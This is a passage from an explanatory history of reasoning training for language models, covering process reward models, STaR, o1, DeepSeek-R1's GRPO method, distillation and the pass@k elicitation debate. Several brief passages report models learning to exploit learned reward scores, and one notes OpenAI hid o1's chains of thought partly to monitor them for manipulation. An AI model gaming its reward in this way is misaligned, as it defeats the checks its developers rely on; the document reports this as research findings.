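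The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08. For each of 500 held-out problems, the generator model wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and the system submitted the one with the highest score. It solved 78.2 per cent of the problems. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On recent examination questions that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, the process model scored 72.9 per cent, the outcome model 63.8 and the majority vote 61.3.

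These two reward models had learned from different data, so the comparison was unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process model instead of humans to label them. The models that learned from step labels still did clearly better. This does not necessarily contradict the findings of Uesato and colleagues, who had far fewer step labels and easier problems.

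The 78.2 per cent came from search. Lightman and colleagues did not train the generator with reinforcement learning, which they called "a natural next step". They had fine-tuned the generator once on its own correct solutions, which is the first half of a STaR round, but only to make it put each step on a new line.

Process rewards looked like the better choice in 2023, but they are harder to use for training than for search. Step labels are expensive, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) is one of several attempts to generate them automatically. According to Shao and colleagues, about a fifth of the labels in OpenAI's dataset are wrong. A more basic problem is that a model trained on a reward model's scores can learn to exploit their errors, whereas in search the reward model only chooses among existing solutions. For this reason,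 *VeriGate* (2026) calls it problematic to rely naively on process reward models as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts a learned judge, which a model can game, with an automatic check.

### Two last steps in early 2024

STaR needs questions with known answers, which limits it to subjects where someone has collected them. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, tried to learn reasoning from ordinary web text instead. After every token, the model writes several short hidden thoughts. A thought earns a reward if it makes the words that actually come next easier to predict:

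reward = log-probability of the true next words with this thought − the average for all thoughts at the same place

If three thoughts give log-probabilities of −2, −3 and −4, the average is −3, so the rewards are 1, 0 and −1. Training then makes the first thought more likely. The researchers dropped the negative rewards because training was more stable without them.

*Quiet-STaR* applied this method to Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Without any training on the benchmarks, the model's accuracy when answering directly rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on CommonsenseQA. The hidden thoughts made little difference to the average token and helped mainly with difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem. They did not replace visible steps, since on a sample of 128 GSM8K problems the model without hidden thoughts scored 40.6 per cent when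 it wrote out its reasoning and the most common of eight answers was chosen. Adding hidden thoughts raised this to 47.7 per cent. They also made the model generate many extra tokens for every token of output, an overhead that *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tried to remove by training the model in stages to do without them.

DeepSeekMath, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in February 2024, used a more conventional approach and got much higher scores. Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three stages.

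| Stage | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with 120 billion tokens of mathematical web text | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.2% | 51.7% |

The final MATH score was close to those of two general models, GPT-4 (52.9 per cent) and Google's Gemini Ultra (53.2 per cent). Reinforcement learning added only the last 4.9 points. It used a learned reward model and a new algorithm, GRPO, which DeepSeek later used to train R1. Scores also rose on tests outside the reinforcement learning data, such as from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent on a Chinese school mathematics set.

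Shao and colleagues then examined what the last stage had changed. Majority voting over several answers became more accurate, but pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, did not improve. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made right answers more frequent among those the model could already produce, rather than improving its basic ability. The model's outputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the experiment did not test what happens when training can make chains of reasoning much longer.

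### Chat models that show their working

Most people met written reasoning through ordinary chat models. Developers put worked solutions into the fine-tuning data, and the models learned to answer in the same form. By 2024, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote out their steps by default when given a reasoning problem, as Sprague, Yin and colleagues observed in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024). Researchers who wanted a direct answer had to ask for one, with an instruction such as "immediately generate the answer", and check that the model had complied.

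Training on such data in DeepSeekMath's second stage raised its MATH score by 10.6 points before any reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues point out that human solutions are expensive, differ from what the model would have written itself, and offer no clear route to problems their writers cannot solve. A loop like STaR's avoids the last limitation as long as the model sometimes finds the answer and the answer can be checked.

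A 2024 chat model therefore already had at least part of the gain that Wei and colleagues found with prompts. When a reasoning model beats such a chat model on mathematics, the improvement is in addition to the gain from ordinary chain of thought.

Chain of thought also helped on a narrower range of tasks than its reputation suggested. Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. On average, writing out the steps added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8 per cent, and even that overstates the method's benefit, because the longer answers used more computation.

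Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. The largest gain was 66.9 points, on GSM8K, while scores on common sense and reading comprehension barely changed. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, up to 95 per cent of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues had models write a plan for each problem, which for mathematics was a short Python program. The model then answered directly from the plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to software to run. For many of the datasets and models, having a plan explained little of the gain. Working through the plan helped much more, and the software usually did best. The written steps helped mainly with carrying out calculations and keeping track of intermediate results. This fits the serial explanation of chain of thought better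 than the idea that deliberation improves every kind of answer. In September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1, they concluded that the field should move beyond prompts and suggested, among other directions, "models more heavily fine-tuned for CoT".

### Whether the precursors make o1 continuous

STaR came out thirty months before o1. In between, researchers published work on step-level rewards, hidden reasoning learned from web text, and reinforcement learning that brought a small open model close to GPT-4 on competition mathematics. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) lists several other works that had adopted STaR's loop. OpenAI's own researchers had publicly named the next step sixteen months before o1. People who think progress is continuous can cite this record as support for Christiano's first premise, that somebody builds the worse version before the good one.

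The evidence is less favourable to Christiano's second premise, that the worse version does almost as much. STaR scored 10.7 per cent on GSM8K, far below the 56.9 per cent that the largest PaLM model reached with a prompt. DeepSeekMath approached the leading models on one subject, mathematics, but did not pass them. Two other precursors set or approached records. Uesato and colleagues raised the best GSM8K result from 83.2 to 87.3 per cent, and Lightman and colleagues reached 78.2 per cent on MATH, well above GPT-4's usual score. But both systems had to choose among dozens or thousands of solutions per problem, and neither was a general model that people could use.

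The step to o1 was much larger than any change that the published work of the previous two years had produced in a leading general model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, compare o1's December 2024 version with GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model of May 2024. The score rose from 9.3 to 79.2 per cent on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and from 74.6 to 96.4 per cent on MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out. On MMLU it rose by less than five points. Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to reinforcement learning. That gives it too much credit, because o1 also uses much more inference compute and seven months of other improvements separate the two models.

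An idea can produce a discontinuity in results even if earlier versions of it existed. Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939, six years before the first bomb, but AI Impacts still counts the bomb as a large discontinuity. Its method doesn't consider how old the underlying idea is.

Most of the precursors used small models and short chains, which suggests why the results could jump while the method developed gradually. GPT-J reached 10.7 per cent on GSM8K with STaR's loop, while DeepMind's model, with over ten times the parameters and better pretraining, reached 64 per cent with one answer per question. The two teams ran the loop somewhat differently, so scale alone may not explain the difference. Still, a forecaster who judged the method by its effect on GPT-J would have badly underestimated it.

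Between May 2023 and September 2024, OpenAI may also have trained a series of steadily better reasoning models that nobody outside the company saw. In that case, its staff saw gradual progress where the public saw a jump. One estimate places a break in the general trend in spring 2024, before o1 was available. Unreleased models matter little for Christiano's prediction about the economy, because they cannot transform industries that have no access to them.

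## September 2024 onwards: reinforcement learning on long reasoning

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), also included scores for the full model, which users could not yet try. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into easier ones, and try a different approach when one wasn't working.

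### What OpenAI published about o1

OpenAI compared o1 with its chat model GPT-4o. Codeforces is a programming contest site that gives competitors Elo ratings, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The percentages are based on one answer per question.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
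| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains were largest on problems that required calculation. On GPQA Diamond, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but by less than 8 in biology. Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary chain of thought. On some writing and language tasks, human judges did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's.

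Some of the comparisons are rough. OpenAI tested o1 at its highest setting for inference compute, and the announcement's text gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12 per cent, not 9.3. DeepSeek later reported 74.6 per cent for GPT-4o on MATH-500, so the 60.3 in the table may understate GPT-4o's ability. These differences are too small to explain the gap on AIME, where even a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score to only 13.4 per cent.

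Sampling many answers still helped o1. A vote over 64 answers raised its AIME score to 83 per cent, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules. With 50 submissions per problem it scored 213 points, about the middle of the field, and with 10,000 it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

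OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used at inference. Accuracy rises smoothly on both. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal steps to the right multiply the computation by the same factor. If each doubling added 5 percentage points, for example, raising accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent would take four doublings, or sixteen times the computation.

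Each point on the training graph is a model with different weights. On the inference graph the weights stay the same, so performance rises without any change to the model, as it did with majority voting in 2022. Neither graph has a threshold at which reasoning suddenly starts to work. This is consistent with OpenAI's staff having seen gradual progress where the public saw a jump.

OpenAI did not disclose the amounts of computation, the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model. It also hid o1's chains of thought and showed users only a model-written summary. One reason was that OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the chains for signs of manipulation, which requires leaving them unaltered, and did not want users to see reasoning it had not trained to be acceptable. Another was competitive advantage, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took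 to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning.

### How the training works

Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics, and published its weights and a detailed account of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which gives this account, appeared in *Nature* that September.

It begins with an experimental model called R1-Zero. The researchers suspected that human solutions would limit what a model could discover, so they applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The base model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Training repeats four steps:

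1. Put a question into a short template that asks for the reasoning first and then the answer, each between its own pair of markers. The template gives no advice on how to reason.
2. Have the model write 16 answers, choosing tokens partly at random so that the answers differ.
3. Check each answer automatically. For mathematics, software compares the final result with the known one, and for programming it runs the code on test cases. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. There is a separate reward for using the markers correctly.
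4. Adjust the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. Then repeat with new questions.

This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. DeepSeek used questions from mathematics, programming, science and logic, but left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. Each update used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers in total, and R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates.

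The rule for adjusting the weights is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek had introduced with DeepSeekMath. Training changes the weights to increase this quantity:

J = average over questions of (1/G) × Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢ × Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × Dᵢ ]

- G is the number of answers sampled for each question, and Σᵢ adds up the bracket for answers i = 1 to G.
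- Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, meaning how much better it did than the rest of its group. It equals (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards, where rᵢ is the reward for answer i.
- ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. It starts at 1 and rises as the answer becomes more likely.
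- clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) equals ρᵢ, except that it cannot go below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε. The number ε sets how far one batch of answers can move the model.
- Dᵢ is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, an earlier copy of the same model. It equals u − log u − 1, where u is the probability of answer i under the reference model divided by its probability under the current weights. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.
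- β is the weight of this penalty, which DeepSeek set to 0.001.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every token in the two right answers more likely, including any false starts that the model later corrected, and makes the tokens in the six wrong answers less likely. STaR, by comparison, discarded wrong answers.

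If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage rises to +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question.

The clip limits the size of each change. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a right answer with an advantage of 1.73 increases J only until the answer is 1.2 times as likely as before. Raising it further adds nothing to J until the model has written new answers. DeepSeek used a far looser limit, ε = 10, in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. The researchers found that a lower value made training ignore many tokens, while a higher one could make it unstable.

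PPO, the usual algorithm before GRPO, estimates advantages with a second neural network about as large as the model itself. That network must predict from a half-written answer whether the final result will be right, which is difficult when the model may later revise the answer. GRPO uses the group's average instead. In a test on MATH with a small model, PPO nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit seems to be that it needs less compute and is easier to run.

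A later variant of GRPO called DAPO, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), drops the penalty D and gives every token in a group the same weight. A common form of GRPO gives every answer the same weight, regardless of length. Under that form, each token of a 10,000-token wrong answer counts a tenth as much as each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer. This weakens the pressure against long wrong answers, so some of the growth in length seen with that form may be a side effect of the formula.

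The model learns nothing from a group without a right answer, so the method depends on what the base model can already do. If a model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 100, a group of 16 contains at least one right answer about 15 per cent of the time. At 1 attempt in 10,000, this falls to 0.16 per cent. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, as their longer answers became repetitive. It worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. It also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba specialised in mathematics, so size isn't the only factor. That model reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version with ordinary fine-tuning.

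### What changed during R1-Zero's training

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and majority voting raised it further to 86.7 per cent. On MATH, it soon reached 90 to 95 per cent on the easier problems and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55 to 90 per cent.

The starting figure of 15.6 per cent exaggerates the gain, because a base model is a weak comparison. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base, scored 39.2 per cent. R1-Zero beat it by about 39 points, compared with 62 over the base model.

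R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The researchers initially cut off answers at 32,768 tokens and doubled this limit after 8,200 updates, when both length and accuracy jumped. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in other experiments, answers first got shorter while the model learned individual skills, then lengthened as it learned to plan.

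Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent only after about 8,000 updates. In one answer, the model stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and reworked the problem from the beginning.

The base model may already have had some of these habits before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They ran the Qwen2-Math-7B experiment partly for this reason, since that model came out a month before o1 and could not have learned from its reasoning. Its improvement on AIME shows that at least a smaller gain was possible without copying o1.

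Memorised test questions could also explain the high scores. To rule this out, the researchers tested R1, the finished model, on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training. R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4o and 22 per cent for V3.

Higher accuracy doesn't always mean that the model is using its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, applied RLVR to a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, then cut its reasoning short at different points to see whether the answer changed. On 18 of them the answer hardly changed, so it was practically fixed before the reasoning began. On puzzles like these, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The reasoning reliably became more important to the answer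 only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The models were small, and a little fine-tuning on good reasoning before RLVR largely solved the problem.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it often failed to follow instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable chains of thought. R1-Zero wrote the originals, and human annotators and V3 helped to rewrite them in a conversational style.
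2. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were chains of thought, mainly from the stage 2 model, of which DeepSeek kept only those with right answers, much as STaR had done. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. More reinforcement learning, with verifiable rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

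DeepSeek used the learned rewards only for the last 400 updates. When it trained for longer on the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a similar reason for the order of the stages, which is that learned rewards become usable only once the reasoning skills are firmly in place.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
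|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

R1-Zero was already almost as good as R1 at competition mathematics, and it did better on the science questions. R1's extra training stages mainly improved programming and made the model pleasant to use. According to Hu and colleagues, this combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning has become the dominant way to train reasoning models.

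The researchers also tried two methods that had looked promising in 2023, but checking only the final answer turned out to be enough. Process reward models, which score each step, did not work well because steps are hard to define and judge, and because the model learned to exploit the scores. Tree search of the kind AlphaGo used did not work well either, since a text can continue in far more ways than a board game.

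The training was also cheap. DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. This doesn't include the base model or the earlier experiments on smaller models. A gain of 40 points on AIME for a few hundred thousand dollars is hard to reconcile with Christiano's argument that big leaps become rare once an industry spends billions. But OpenAI may have spent much more finding the method, and DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach could work when it began its final training runs.

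### How cheaply the behaviour transfers

Once one model can reason at length, others can learn to do so by imitation. In distillation, a smaller model learns from text that a stronger model has written. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, with no reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
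|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. It did much worse on GPQA Diamond, which also requires extensive scientific knowledge. Distillation therefore passes on a way of solving problems more easily than the knowledge a larger model acquired in pretraining.

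The last two rows compare distillation with the method used for R1-Zero. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME after more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent when it was instead trained to imitate R1. Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is the better choice for small models, but that surpassing human abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

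Far fewer examples can be enough. In early 2025, academic researchers created a model called s1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with long reasoning written by one of Google's models. s1 rivaled o1-preview on competition mathematics. Such a large effect from so little data suggests that much of the ability was already in the Qwen model, a possibility the next section examines.

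If OpenAI had published o1's chains of thought, competitors could have used them to train their own models through distillation. Distillation can also spread a new ability from one developer to many within months, including to models too small to have learned it through reinforcement learning.

### From one laboratory to the whole industry

Other developers followed quickly. In January 2025, the same month as R1, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi k1.5, which also learned long reasoning through reinforcement learning without process reward models or tree search. Since two laboratories succeeded with such similar methods, R1 probably did not depend on some peculiarity of DeepSeek's model. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could answer immediately or reason first, and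 developers could limit how many tokens it used for reasoning.

At first OpenAI kept reasoning models separate from its chat models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* describes o3 and o4-mini as one family and GPT models such as GPT-4.1 as another, and advises different prompts for each. GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined the two. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes a fast model, a deeper reasoning model, and a router that chooses between them for each request.

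By 2026, long reasoning was a normal part of leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Yu and colleagues described RLVR as a standard part of training. Many of these models set their own reasoning length. R1 had already learned to do this to some extent, using fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 for the hardest competition problems. But models can misjudge how long they need. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to count the references in a document. It gave the wrong answer, 77, in less than five seconds. In a new conversation, it reasoned for about 400 seconds and got the right number.

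### From mathematics to tasks with tools

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but its training procedure can be extended to such tools because a model uses them by writing text. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. The whole sequence of commands, results and reasoning counts as one answer in the GRPO formula, and the reward depends on whether the task succeeded. The update applies only to the tokens that the model wrote, because the model does not control what the tools return.

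Software repair suits reinforcement learning because programmers already write automatic tests. DeepSeek's data included 8,000 bugs from real projects, each with a description, the faulty code and tests that the corrected code had to pass. But R1 improved little on V3 at this kind of work, scoring 49.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, against V3's 42.0 per cent. According to Guo and colleagues, testing each attempt took so long that DeepSeek had not yet applied much reinforcement learning to software engineering.

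Longer tasks make this problem worse. Sixteen attempts at an hour-long task use sixteen hours of machine time and produce only sixteen rewards, with no indication of which step went wrong. A model also has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything. Developers therefore have a reason to start with mathematics and short programs, which take moments to check, and move to longer tasks as the models improve.

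OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to search the web or run code while reasoning. It advertises that its 2026 model GPT-5.5 uses fewer reasoning tokens, which matters most in long tasks with many tools. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that other researchers have been applying R1's methods to subjects outside mathematics and programming. Training a model this way remains harder for work that has no reliable automatic check. For writing, DeepSeek had to use human examples and learned reward models instead.

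### What is left of the 2022 prompt

ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a reasoning benchmark, described o1 as the full realisation of "let's think step by step", applied during training as well as when the model answers. If the model has learned in training to reason step by step, adding the prompt should make little difference. From the start, OpenAI advised developers in its o1 documentation to avoid chain-of-thought prompts because the model already reasons internally, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI later repeated the advice for its other reasoning models in a guide that warned against "boomer prompts", according to The Decoder.

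Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). They asked eight models each of the 198 questions 25 times with each of two instructions, one to answer directly and the other to "Think step by step". The table gives the change in average accuracy for the models they highlight.

| Model | Type | Change with "Think step by step" |
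|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Chat model | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat model | +11.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chat model | +4.4 points (not statistically significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning model | +3.1 points |
| o3-mini | Reasoning model | +2.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning model | −3.3 points |

The chain-of-thought prompt added 20 to 80 per cent to the reasoning models' response time and hardly changed their accuracy. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues' version of the prompt had raised scores by 30 points on GSM8K and 61 on MultiArith. Those benchmarks are easier and chain of thought is especially useful on them, which explains part of the difference. Comparing chat and reasoning models on the same questions is more reliable, and it shows a clearly smaller effect for reasoning models.

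Even the chat models' gains were partly artificial, because the direct-answer instruction kept them from writing out reasoning. When Meincke and colleagues asked the questions with no instruction at all, many of these models wrote out some reasoning by default.

The eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 generally no longer help recent models either. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested them on recent open chat models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. After the researchers corrected a scoring error, the models generally did at least as well on GSM8K without the examples. The standard scoring software had taken the last number in a response as the answer and misread the format that the models used without examples, which made the examples appear to help. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference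 for most models, which suggests they largely ignored the content. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, still benefited from the examples.

Every prompt in this experiment included an instruction to reason step by step, so it tested only the effect of the examples. It also didn't include reasoning models. Guo and colleagues found that worked examples consistently lowered R1's scores, and they recommend stating only the problem and the desired format.

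Prompts still affect how long a model reasons. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 takes account of phrases such as "think hard about this", and *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* recommends asking models to think hard because they are inconsistent in choosing when to do so themselves. In 2022, a similar phrase got a model to write steps it would otherwise have skipped. Now such a phrase is mainly a request for more inference compute from a model that would have reasoned anyway.

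These tests are direct evidence that training now achieves something that used to require elicitation. They do not show that training did only this, because GPT-4o already wrote out steps without being asked, and o1 still outperformed it.

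## 2025 to 2026: did the training add ability or bring out what was there?

A model's improvement after RLVR has two possible explanations. The elicitation explanation is that the base model could already produce the right reasoning but rarely did, and training made it reliable. The new-ability explanation is that training taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

If the training only brought out what was there, o1 was a late discovery of abilities that pretraining had already built, much like chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. Gains from RLVR should then run out once training has brought out whatever each base model contains. If the training added new abilities, reinforcement learning is a second source of progress that can keep adding to what pretraining supplies.

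### Counting the problems solved in k attempts

To tell the two readings apart, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Since nobody knows *p*, researchers sample *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

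estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and *k* = 3, there are 120 possible groups and 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 53 per cent. This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Putting *c/n* = 0.2 into the first formula gives 49 per cent, and this shortcut is too low on average.

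A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256. Suppose a benchmark has only two problems:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A | 2% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 2% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model scores far higher with one attempt, but the base model scores higher with 35 or more. The base model rarely solved two of the problems. After training, the model often solved one of them and never solved the other, and it solved no problem that the base model could not.

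### The crossover

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models that other groups had trained with RLVR with the models they started from. For mathematics, the starting points were Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples.

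With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results. Shao and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that reinforcement learning did not improve pass@k, but they had seen this in only a single model.

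Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
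| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5 points. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave much the same result. All of them left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so training made the model reliable on only some of the problems the base model could already solve within 256 attempts.

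The lists of solved problems also favour the view that training brought out existing ability. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

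Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model trained to imitate R1's reasoning scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect added ability when it occurs. The 1,000 examples that taught s1 long reasoning also came from a stronger model, so they may have added ways of solving problems as well as bringing out what the Qwen model behind s1 already had.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning ability of current RLVR models is limited by that of their base models. On the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they say they are not claiming that reinforcement learning can never go further, and they accept that larger models and more training data could change the result.

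### Better answers without training

A high pass@256 has a practical drawback, which is that somebody has to recognise the correct answer among 256. The best support for the elicitation reading therefore comes from a method that needs neither training nor an answer key. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed how they sampled from a base model so that it favoured complete answers to which the model gave a high probability:

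new probability of an answer = pᵅ ÷ (sum of pᵅ over all possible answers)

Here *p* is the model's original probability for the whole answer, and α is a number above 1, often 4. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that this differs from the usual way of making a model less random, which sharpens the choice of each token separately.

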